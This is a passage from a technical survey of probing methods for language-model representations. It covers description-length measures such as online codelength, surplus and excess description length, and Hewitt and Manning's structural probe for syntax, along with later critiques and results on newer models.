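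The same thing happens with ELMo. Whitney and colleagues used Voita and Titov's code to compute codelengths for parts of speech with different amounts of data. Their figures are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type-level | 885 | 92,403 |
| First contextual | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| Second contextual | 1,018 | 65,469 |

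The type-level layer has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with 474,838. One likely reason is that a probe can learn a common word's usual tag sooner from a vector that contains only the word, but can never learn from that vector how context changes the tag.

Handwritten digits showed a similar reversal between vectors from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the images, and vectors from a network trained to classify photographs. With 60 labelled digits, the autoencoder's vectors gave the shorter code, at 94 nats against 123. With 31,936 digits, the photograph network's vectors gave the shorter code, at 2,165 nats against 4,898.

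Voita and Titov's comparison between real and random tags on ELMo's type-level layer should also reverse in a large enough corpus, provided that the probe is big enough to memorise the vocabulary. New word types become rarer as a corpus grows, so the average code length per random tag would keep falling. The average for real tags could not fall below the uncertainty about the tag given only the word.

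### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues' remedy is to count only the bits spent on the way to a stated level of performance. A researcher chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the loss at which the task counts as solved. With $L(i)$ for the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on $i$ labels, the surplus description length is

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

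This is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$. Once the probe reaches the tolerance, further labels add nothing to the sum, as long as more data never makes the probe worse.

In the invented example with 1,000 labels, a tolerance of 0.1 bits gives representation A a surplus of 140 bits and B a surplus of 270. If Alice had another 1,000 labels to send and the loss stayed at 0.1, the codelengths would rise to 340 and 470, but each surplus would stay the same. With a tolerance of 0.05, neither probe has solved the task by the end of the data, so the researcher can report only that the surplus is at least 190 bits for A and at least 320 for B.

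At a tolerance of 0.1 nats, ELMo's first contextual layer had a surplus of 2,765 nats and the second had a surplus of 7,070. The type-level layer did not reach the tolerance even with all 474,838 labels, so its surplus is known only to be above 40,883 nats. With 461 labels, none of the three layers reached it. A researcher would learn that 461 labels were too few, whereas ordinary codelengths would still have ranked the layers.

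A simpler measure from the same paper is the ε sample complexity, the smallest number of labels that brings the expected loss down to the tolerance ε. In the invented example, A needs 200 labels and B needs 400 for a tolerance of 0.2 bits. Both need 400 for a tolerance of 0.1 bits, although the probe on B makes much worse predictions before that point. Surplus description length also takes account of how the probe performs before it reaches the target.

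Both measures depend on the researcher's choices. In the example with the 100-bit string, the noisy copy has no surplus at a tolerance of 0.5 bits and an infinite surplus at 0.4, so the ranking depends on the tolerance. This is better than a ranking that depends on how many sentences someone happened to label, because the researcher has to say what counts as success. For benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance. They acknowledge that their measures also depend on the probe and how it is trained.

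### Probe family and block schedule

Codelength depends on the probe family, just as usable information does. For the label that records whether two coordinates differ, a linear probe's codelength grows as fast as that of the uniform code, while a probe with a hidden layer can learn the rule, after which the remaining labels take almost no bits to send. Voita and Titov's ten settings do not test this kind of dependence, because all ten probes have at least one hidden layer.

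The block schedule can also change the result. If Alice and Bob used only two blocks for the invented labels, ending at 400 and 1,000, A and B would both need 400 + 60 = 460 bits, because the whole difference between them falls within the first block. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, so each new block is about as large as all the earlier ones together. This requires training only ten probes, but Alice sends the last half of the labels without retraining the probe. Smaller blocks would follow the learning curve more closely but take longer to compute. The order of the examples also affects the result, especially in small datasets, so Whitney and colleagues average over several random samples.

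*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) reduces the computation in another way. It applies the online code to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series, and updates a single probe with a mixture of new and older examples instead of retraining it on everything so far. It also uses a control task, and by its criterion a selective probe should do no better on that task than the uniform code. The probe of ELMo's type-level layer would fail this requirement, since its online code for random tags was about 17 times shorter than the uniform code. The code was that short because the same words keep recurring with the same tags.

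Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. Minimum description length is a principle for choosing between families of models on one dataset. Description-length probing instead uses one family of probes on two datasets, the vectors from two networks. For simple models, a standard approximation gives the description length of a model with $p$ weights as $\tfrac{p}{2}\log n$, plus a term that hardly matters when the number of examples $n$ is large. This length depends only on the size of the probe and the dataset, so it would be the same for both networks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore question whether codelength is a better way to compare them.

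Comparing two sets of vectors is legitimate, since the question is how much each one helps Bob with the same labels. The approximation is also very inaccurate at this scale. Voita and Titov's smallest probe has about 53,000 weights, and for 950,028 labels the formula gives about 530 kilobits to describe the probe. The whole online message for the real tags on ELMo's type-level layer, including the labels, took only 164 kilobits. The formula assumes far more examples per weight than these experiments have, so it cannot show that the probe takes the same number of bits to describe for every representation.

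Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that plain accuracy was enough to tell BERT from an untrained copy after they filtered the test set. They removed every test item that also occurred in the training data with only one label, since a probe could answer it from memory. On the Penn Treebank, this removed 97% of the words. A linear probe then labelled 83% of the remaining words correctly using BERT's vectors and 25% using the untrained copy's. They conclude that large datasets may not need description-length probes, but add that this is not a general criticism of the method. Accuracy on the filtered test set still does not show how many labels a probe needed.

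### Is the remainder really the cost of the probe?

In the online code, Alice sends Bob only encoded labels, but Bob ends up with a trained probe. Until recently, the idea that the bits beyond the final loss describe the probe was only a heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it. The paper defines regret as the online codelength minus the trained model's loss on the same labels. Under one condition, the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights is based on how often the training procedure would produce them, given the same inputs and the various labels those inputs might have had.

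The condition is that the trained model must give the full set of training labels a probability at least as high as someone could assign to them after seeing only the inputs and the trained weights. This fails when the model fits poorly, and also when it memorises so strongly that its weights reveal the labels. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly for neural networks, so they tested whether the regret tracks the gap between training and test loss, and found a correlation of 0.92 across 540 image classifiers. In a second experiment with 99 networks, three that had barely learned the task had a negative regret, which is impossible for a description length.

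These were whole image networks trained from scratch, not probes on frozen vectors. A linear probe often fits its labels imperfectly, so the theorem may not cover it. Even where the theorem applies, the regret is only an upper bound, so a larger regret does not prove the probe is more complex.

Memorisation causes a further problem for splitting the code length between labels and probe. Suppose 1,000 labels are independent coin flips and a large probe eventually memorises them all. The online code takes about 1,000 bits, because no probe can predict the next block. The final probe's loss on its training labels is zero, so subtracting that loss from the code length assigns all 1,000 bits to the probe. The probe has stored these bits without learning anything about a property.

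Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* by subtracting the loss on new examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\mathrm{online}} - n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}$$

For the coin flips, the test loss is 1 bit per label, so the excess description length is about zero. For representations A and B, it is 140 and 270 bits if the final probes have a test loss of 0.1. Researchers can compute excess description length for any amount of data, without choosing a tolerance or knowing the best possible loss. As the data grow, it converges to surplus description length if training approaches the best possible loss. It depends on the training method, including the learning rate. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as correct, since some methods extract information from data more efficiently than others.

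They developed the measure for fine-tuning, where training changes the network's own weights. They ask whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Two models can fail a task equally badly at first, even though one needs only a few examples to succeed. Their question is close to the one Voita and Titov ask about vectors, but their theory paper answers it only for simplified cases and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

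### Structure and noise for a limited reader

A long code can mean that a property takes many examples to learn or that it is largely unpredictable. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define these two quantities separately for a reader with limited computing time. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, they take the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(Y \mid X)\big]$$

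where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of the whole dataset. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the reader can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that looks random to that reader. If $X$ consists of a network's vectors, this amounts to a description-length probe with a time limit in place of a probe family.

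Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference between entropy and epiplexity with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 steps under three rules that are equally short to write down. The first rule produces a repeating pattern, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. The second produces chaos, and the model learned almost nothing, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. The third produces complex but partly predictable patterns, and the model kept improving for a long time, which gave a high epiplexity.

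The first two cases show why a researcher should report both parts of a codelength. If the probe takes few bits to describe, the property may be easy to read or the probe may have learned nothing, and only the number of bits needed to encode the labels distinguishes the two.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area under the loss curve above the final loss, the same subtraction that Voita and Titov use. They say this estimate is not rigorous because both codelengths in the subtraction may be longer than necessary, so their difference is not a reliable bound in either direction. They add that the argument does not guarantee that the resulting program runs within the time limit.

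Finzi and colleagues' more rigorous alternative, requential coding, measures the model's description length directly. A teacher model generates artificial training examples, and Alice sends them to Bob, who trains a student model on them. The number of bits needed for each example is roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, so Alice sends very few bits once the student agrees with the teacher. She doesn't have to encode the accidental details of real data, because any typical example from the teacher will do. The method takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. In their tests, the simple estimate was usually several times larger than the rigorous one, but the two mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. This supports using the online code to compare representations, but it is also a reason not to take the code's split into label bits and probe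 bits literally.

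## What does it mean for a sentence's syntax to be stored as distances?

A codelength measures how much effort it takes to read out a property, but not what form the property takes in the vectors. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests the hypothesis that distances between a sentence's word vectors reflect distances between the words in its parse tree, and that a single way of measuring distance works for every sentence. The structural probe is a linear map trained to find that measure.

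### From a tree to distances

In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word *store* comes right before *was* but is four edges away from it in the dependency tree. *Chef* is only one edge from *was*, because it is the chef who was out of food. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanied the paper, uses this sentence to explain why a language model might need the tree. A model that linked *store* to *was* would predict the wrong continuation of the story.

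The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, since two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) states this as a one-to-one correspondence and adds that the ranking of the distances is enough to determine the tree. A network that stores the distances has stored every edge of the tree, but not which of the two words joined by an edge is the head.

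A word's vector also has to encode its meaning and much else, so the raw distances between vectors need not match the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore multiply each vector by a matrix $B$, which can keep the directions that matter for syntax and discard the rest. For the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words in a sentence, the squared distance is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

To compute it, one subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by $B$, squares each number and adds up the squares. Training adjusts $B$ to minimise the gap between these squared distances and the tree distances $d_T$:

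$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

The outer sum runs over the training sentences and the inner one over all pairs of words in a sentence. Dividing by the square of the number of words, $|s|^2$, stops long sentences from dominating. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs but only 19 edges, so nine-tenths of its training targets are for pairs that do not share an edge.

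The network stays frozen and $B$ is the same for every sentence, so the probe's distance between two words depends only on their two vectors. For the probe to place *store* four edges from *was*, the network must already have encoded the relevant information about the rest of the sentence in those vectors.

### A verb with three dependents

A small example shows why the distances are squared. In "Maria gave him flowers", *Maria*, *him* and *flowers* all depend on *gave*, so each is one edge from the verb and two edges from the others. Suppose that multiplication by $B$ places the verb at the origin and its dependents one unit away along three perpendicular axes.

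| Word | Position | Squared distance to *gave* | To *Maria* | To *him* | To *flowers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gave | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maria | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| him | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| flowers | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The squared distance between any two points equals their distance in the tree. By Pythagoras' theorem, two perpendicular steps of length 1 lead to a point whose squared distance from the start is 1 + 1 = 2.

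Plain distances cannot match this tree, however many dimensions the space has. *Maria* and *him* would each have to be 1 unit from *gave* and 2 units from each other, which is possible only if *gave* is the midpoint of a straight line between them. By the same argument, *gave* must also be the midpoint between *Maria* and *flowers*. *Him* and *flowers* would then be at the same point, although they should be 2 units apart.

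*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof to explain why Hewitt and Manning had needed squared distances. The contradiction arises wherever a word has three neighbours in the tree, so plain distances can exactly match only trees that are unbranched chains.

With squared distances, every tree has an exact solution. Coenen and colleagues give each edge its own perpendicular direction and place each word one unit from its head in that direction. If we add *fresh* to make *Maria gave him fresh flowers*, the new word needs a fourth axis and goes to (0, 0, 1, 1). The path from *fresh* to *Maria* has three edges, and the squared distance between the two words is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A sentence of $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, adds in a companion note that any two exact solutions for the same tree differ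 only by rotation or reflection.

Powers between 1 and 2 also fail once a word has enough dependents. With a power of 1.5, for example, two dependents of the same verb would have to be about 1.587 units apart, because 1.587 to the power of 1.5 is 2. Four points at distance 1 from the verb can all be that far apart, but among five points, at least one pair must be 1.581 or less apart. For powers above 2, an exact solution always exists, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of its shape.

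Hewitt and Manning had found by experiment that squared distances worked consistently better, and suggested that this might be because of how training adjusts $B$. The geometric argument is a better explanation, because it shows that plain distances give the probe an impossible target. The choice between squared and plain distances matters less for reading out the tree, because the tree depends only on the order of the distances, and taking the square root of every trained distance doesn't change that order.

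This doesn't explain why a network trained only to predict words would develop such a shape, but Coenen and colleagues point out that a simple procedure can approximate it. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so it is enough to place each word at a random offset of about unit length from its head. In 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between two words four edges apart would then typically be within about 0.2 of four, the correct value.

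*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a less random possibility, where the offset between two words encodes their grammatical relation. The offset cannot depend only on the relation, because two adjectives that modify the same noun would then have the same position, even though they are two edges apart in the syntax tree.

### Recovering the tree

The predicted distances are never exact, so Hewitt and Manning use them to build a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to do this is to go through the pairs of words from closest to most distant, joining each pair unless a path already connects them.

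Suppose the probe predicts these squared distances for "Maria gave him flowers":

| Pair | True distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| gave, Maria | 1 | 0.8 |
| gave, him | 1 | 1.1 |
| him, flowers | 2 | 1.2 |
| gave, flowers | 1 | 1.3 |
| Maria, him | 2 | 1.7 |
| Maria, flowers | 2 | 2.2 |

The first three pairs connect all four words, so the procedure stops before it reaches the pair *gave* and *flowers*. The tree has two of the three true edges and wrongly attaches *flowers* to *him*. Its undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true edges recovered, is 67%. Hewitt and Manning leave punctuation out of this score.

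UUAS depends mainly on whether the probe ranks the shortest distances correctly. Hewitt and Manning's second measure, the distance Spearman correlation (DSpr), uses all the distances. For each word, they rank the other words by true distance and by predicted distance, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. In the earlier sentence "She stayed while I lit the fire", the true ranking for *fire* starts with *lit* and *the* and ends with *She*. They average the correlations within each sentence length from 5 to 50 words, and then across lengths. A probe that predicted double the true distance for every pair of words would still have a perfect DSpr of 1, because the order would be right.

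### Depth as length

Distances are the same in both directions, so they do not show which of two linked words is the head. Hewitt and Manning's companion probe supplies this from depth, the number of edges between a word and the root of the tree. It looks for a matrix under which a word's squared length matches its depth:

$$\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2 \approx \mathrm{depth}(w_i)$$

When two words share an edge, the deeper one is the dependent. In the example with Maria, *gave* is at the origin, so its squared length is 0. Each of its three dependents has a squared length of 1, and *fresh* has a squared length of 2. The same positions therefore give both distances and depths in this ideal case, but Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix for each in their experiments.

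They scored the depth probe by how often it predicted the smallest depth for the root, and by the norm Spearman correlation (NSpr), which compares the true and predicted rankings of words by depth.

### Results on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning trained both probes on the Penn Treebank and compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines. The simplest joins each word to the next in a chain and uses no probe. The second is ELMo's type-level layer. The third represents each word as a weighted average of all the type-level vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve with each additional word of distance from that word. The fourth passes the type-level vectors through a recurrent network of ELMo's size with random weights.

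| Representation | UUAS (%) | DSpr | Root correct (%) | NSpr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-order chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, type-level layer | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained recurrent network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
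| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain's score means that nearly half of the true edges join neighbouring words. A UUAS of 50% is therefore not evidence of syntax, and the trained networks have to score much higher to provide it, which they do. The probe on ELMo's first layer recovered 17 percentage points more of the true edges than the probe on the untrained network, whose trees were mostly the chain with simple changes. The probe on BERT-large's layer 15 made fewer than half as many errors as the probe on the untrained network.

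This gap between trained and untrained networks is far wider than the one Zhang and Bowman found for parts of speech with plenty of labeled data. Both the tasks and the probes differ. Zhang and Bowman's probe had a hidden layer, while the structural probe can only rotate, stretch and discard directions. Hewitt and Manning conclude that their probe cannot simply learn to parse from any informative vector. The comparison with untrained networks is stronger for ELMo than for BERT, because their baselines did not include an untrained transformer.

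Depth is easier to guess than distance from the words alone. The type-level layer was far worse than the chain at recovering edges, but it was enough to find the root in 54% of sentences. The root is often the main verb, and a vector that identifies a word is usually enough to tell whether it is a verb. The depth results are therefore weaker evidence of a stored tree than the distance results.

### How many dimensions syntax takes up

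The probe measures distances in a space with as many dimensions as $B$ has rows. For BERT-large, a square $B$ has 1,024 rows and about a million weights. Hewitt and Manning repeated the experiment with fewer rows and found no further gain in UUAS beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. With 64 rows, the probe has about 66,000 weights, not many more than the linear part-of-speech probe.

ELMo and both versions of BERT needed roughly the same number of dimensions, which Hewitt and Manning found curious and did not explain. Part of the reason may be that the number of dimensions needed for an exact match depends on the trees, which are the same for every network. The average Penn Treebank sentence has about 24 words, counting punctuation, and needs 23 dimensions, while a sentence of 50 words needs 49. A space of 64 dimensions is therefore enough for almost any sentence in the collection.

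The finding also suggests that a network can store syntax in a small part of each vector and use the rest for other things. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls this part the syntactic subspace. Coenen and colleagues trained a similar map for word senses on BERT and compared it with Hewitt and Manning's matrix. The map and the matrix seemed to use nearly perpendicular directions, which would let one vector encode both a word's sense and its place in the tree with little interference.

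### How the distances depart from the tree

If BERT matched the trees exactly, every edge would have a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues measured the average squared length for each grammatical relation in layer 16 of BERT-large and found values from about 1.2 to 2.5. Edges to particles, such as *up* in *give up*, were among the shortest, while those within fixed expressions and between a passive verb and its auxiliary were among the longest. Prepositions were unexpectedly close to words they relate to, even where the tree has no edge between them.

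These departures are too regular to be only noise. Google PAIR suggests they might reflect something other than syntax, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence. It also suggests that BERT might store a tree whose edges have different lengths. The second idea fits the geometry, because squared distances can also match such a tree exactly.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, found that the probe's distances vary regularly in ways that the number of edges does not predict. They tested 13 newer language models, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, on questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, one edge joins the eater to the verb, but the probe's distance between those two words was longer with *expect* than with *see*, and shorter with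 *think* than with *see*. This held in every model, at most layers. Chen and Chin suggest one possible explanation from Chomsky's theory of clause structure, in which some clauses form tighter units than others.

### The same probe on newer models

Researchers have since run the structural probe on many other networks. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained 64-dimensional probes on six models, scored the probes on the Penn Treebank's development sentences, and reported the best layer or half-layer of each model.

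| Model | Reads | Best UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | in both directions | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | in both directions | 78.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | left to right | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | left to right | 77.6 |
| ModernBERT-base | in both directions | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences | in both directions | 9.3 |

The oldest model in the table has the highest score, ahead of the far larger GPT-J, so better language models do not necessarily store trees more faithfully in this form. The two left-to-right models come within four points of BERT-base, although each of their vectors depends only on its own word and the words before it.

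The 13 left-to-right models that Chen and Chin probed had lower peak scores than BERT, with a UUAS of 56% to 67% and a DSpr of 0.65 to 0.76. But Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, whose text and annotation scheme differ from those used for BERT, so we cannot conclude from these scores that the models store syntax less well. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) probed 32 models and found that UUAS peaked in the first half of the layers in most of them.

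### What a pass and a fail would show

The structural probe has no fixed score that counts as passing. ELMo and BERT pass in the sense that they do much better than vectors that encode the same words but no learned information about how sentences fit together. Even in the trees recovered from the best layer, about one edge in six is wrong. The essay notes that some of the recovered trees attach *the* to a verb, which no parser would do.

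A successful probe result supports the claim that one linear map brings the squared distances between word vectors close to tree distances in sentence after sentence. This claim is stronger than saying that the vectors contain information about syntax or that a linear classifier can use it, and it also covers pairs of words that have no direct relation. The result does not show that the network uses these distances, and Agarwal and colleagues found that a model's UUAS did not predict how well it told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A good average also does not guarantee equal success on all sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that the probe gets worse as the linked words get further apart.

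The RoBERTa model in the table, which was trained on sentences whose words were in random order, clearly fails. Its score of 9.3% is close to chance, since a tree drawn at random shares about two edges with the true one, or 8% of the edges in a sentence of 24 words. The model probably fails because it could not learn English word order from its training data.

A structural probe's failure does not in general show that a network lacks syntax. A network could store in each word's vector only the word's own position in the sentence and the position of its head. Together, these vectors would contain the whole tree, and a probe trained to predict heads could recover every edge. But the number of edges between two distant words could not be computed from their two vectors alone, because it depends on the words along the path. The structural probe uses only those two vectors, so it would fail even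 if the network had parsed every sentence perfectly.

For the same reason, Hewitt and Manning were not troubled when reviewers suggested probing for each word's head instead, as a parser does. They agreed that a deep neural network probe would almost certainly recover more edges. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe found the head of 89.0% of words on the same layer of ELMo where the structural probe recovered 77.0% of edges, though the scores are not strictly comparable because one counts heads and the other counts undirected edges. But the bilinear probe had low selectivity, so its success is weaker evidence of how ELMo arranges a sentence.

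Hewitt and Manning describe their test as one for "an extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge. A higher score from a parser would show that the tree can be computed from the vectors, but not whether the distances between the vectors already match those in the tree.

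## How far does the structural probe measure syntax and not something simpler?

A structural probe recovers about four-fifths of the edges in English parse trees from BERT's vectors. Some of that success might come from cues simpler than stored syntax. Words that share an edge are often next to each other, and their meanings can also reveal the link. For example, anyone who sees the words *dog*, *ate* and *bone* can guess that the dog ate the bone. The score also depends on what researchers train the probe to predict.

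### Training the same matrix as a parser

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compares the structural probe with a parser that learns the same kind of matrix $B$ and computes distances in the same way. Only the training target differs. The structural probe tries to match every distance in the tree. The parser builds the minimum spanning tree $t'$ from its current distances and compares its total length with that of the true tree $t$:

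$$\text{loss} = \sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 \;-\; \sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(h_i,h_j)^2$$

No tree is shorter than the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is never negative. It is zero when the two trees match.

In the earlier example "Maria gave him flowers", the predicted tree wrongly attached *flowers* to *him*. The squared distances along the true edges were 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, which add up to 3.2. The total for the predicted tree was 3.1, so the parser's loss is 0.1. If training increases the squared distance between *him* and *flowers* from 1.2 to 1.4, the predicted tree becomes the true one and the loss falls to zero. The structural probe's errors over the six pairs of words would still add up to 1.7, so it would have more to learn. The parser only has to place linked words near each other and all others far apart, but the structural probe also has to place words three edges apart further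 from each other than words two edges apart.

The team trained the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr, the correlation between true and predicted distances, in all nine. The team then recalculated DSpr using the number of edges between words in each predicted tree as the distance. The average difference shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

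Oddly, the parser's lead in UUAS nearly disappears in this last comparison. This may be because wrong edges differ in how many distances they distort. Attaching an article to the wrong noun misplaces one word, but attaching a clause to the wrong verb misplaces every word in the clause. UUAS counts each mistake as one error.

The team tentatively recommends UUAS, because parsing researchers already understand it and nobody has shown why DSpr matters more. UUAS is a good choice for measuring how many edges a linear map can recover, but a worse one for testing Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis, which also covers words with no edge between them. A parser can have a perfect UUAS even if its longer distances are meaningless. The 11.1-point difference shows that the structural probe misses many edges that a matrix of the same size can find, but it is not evidence against the hypothesis about distances.

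### Bending the distances

In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) asked whether BERT stores syntax in a form that a linear map cannot read. They tried several kernels, which are functions that replace the probe's linear measure of similarity with a curved one without adding any weights. The most successful was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which turns the squared distance into

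$$2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. The result can never exceed 2, however far apart the words are. The table compares the two probes on multilingual BERT.

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | DSpr, linear | DSpr, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
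| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF results do not support White and colleagues' conclusion that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly. For any given matrix $B$, the RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance does, so both rank pairs of words in the same order. UUAS and DSpr depend only on that order, so a linear probe that used the RBF probe's matrix would get exactly the same scores.

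The gain must come from training, which found a matrix better suited to recovering edges. White and colleagues point out that the RBF curve flattens at long distances, so pairs of words that are far apart in the tree affect training less. This trade-off is much the same as the parser's, and it would explain why UUAS rose in every language while DSpr fell in three.

The polynomial kernel is a better test of non-linear storage because it can change the order of the pairs. It did better than the linear probe on both measures in English and Tamil, and worse on both in the other four languages. These results give little reason to loosen the hypothesis from a linear map to a non-linear one, which would have been necessary if a non-linear kernel had done better on both measures in all six languages.

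White and colleagues also suggest that the RBF kernel works because it resembles BERT's attention. The two formulas match if all the transformed vectors have length 1 and the attention head uses the same matrix for both words. Real heads use two different matrices, and the attentional probe did worse when it had to use the same matrix for both words.

### Sentences of nonsense words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether probes rely on meaning by running them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with invented words in the same grammatical form. "The chef walked to the store" might become "The plosk drined to the smeck". The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do as well as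 before.

Probes trained on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all did worse on nonsense sentences. The UUAS of the parser-style probe fell by 15.4 points on average, though for BERT it stayed 20.4 points above a baseline of type-level embeddings combined with word positions.

The structural probe, scored by DSpr, started with a much smaller lead over its baseline. That baseline ignores the words and links the positions most often linked in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead fell from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017 (77%). GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a chain that links each word to the next.

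These drops probably overstate how much the probes rely on meaning, because an invented word also lacks grammatical information. English speakers know that *put* needs an object and a place, but they can't know what an invented verb like *drine* needs. BERT also splits unfamiliar words into fragments, so BERT itself may analyse the sentence less well. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what BERT encodes. They say a fair test would also train the probe on nonsense sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this.

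*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) combines real words into sentences that make no sense. It replaces each content word with one that occurs elsewhere in the same grammatical context, meaning with the same part of speech, relation to its head and kinds of dependents. For example, a verb with an object is replaced by another verb that can take one. In a small English sample, annotators judged 78% of the sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier replacement method.

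Arps and colleagues created such sentences in five languages and tested DepProbe, an extension of the structural probe that also labels the edges. Its scores fell, but it kept most of its performance. The drop was larger for left-to-right models than for models that read in both directions. They conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of semantics, although the drop suggests that it does so only mostly independently.

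Invented words remove what the network has learned about each word, while the method of Arps and colleagues removes only the plausibility of their combination. The second method is the better test of whether a probe links *dog* to *ate* because dogs eat, and the probe did fairly well on it.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) also found evidence that syntax and meaning are partly separate in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They estimated a sentence's syntax by averaging the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and its meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages. Removing the meaning component from the vectors hardly affected the similarity between sentences with matching syntax, while removing the syntactic component had more effect on the similarity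 between paraphrases. But a sequence of parts of speech is a much cruder description of syntax than a tree, so this is only indirect evidence about structural probes.

### Words that are far apart

Because many syntactic edges join neighbouring words, a probe can learn to favour words that are close together. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 80,000 generated sentences and probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They inserted adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", to separate subject and verb without adding another noun. *Mouse* still depends on *moves*, but the share of these subject-verb links that the probe recovered had fallen by about 40 percentage points by the time the two were three words apart.

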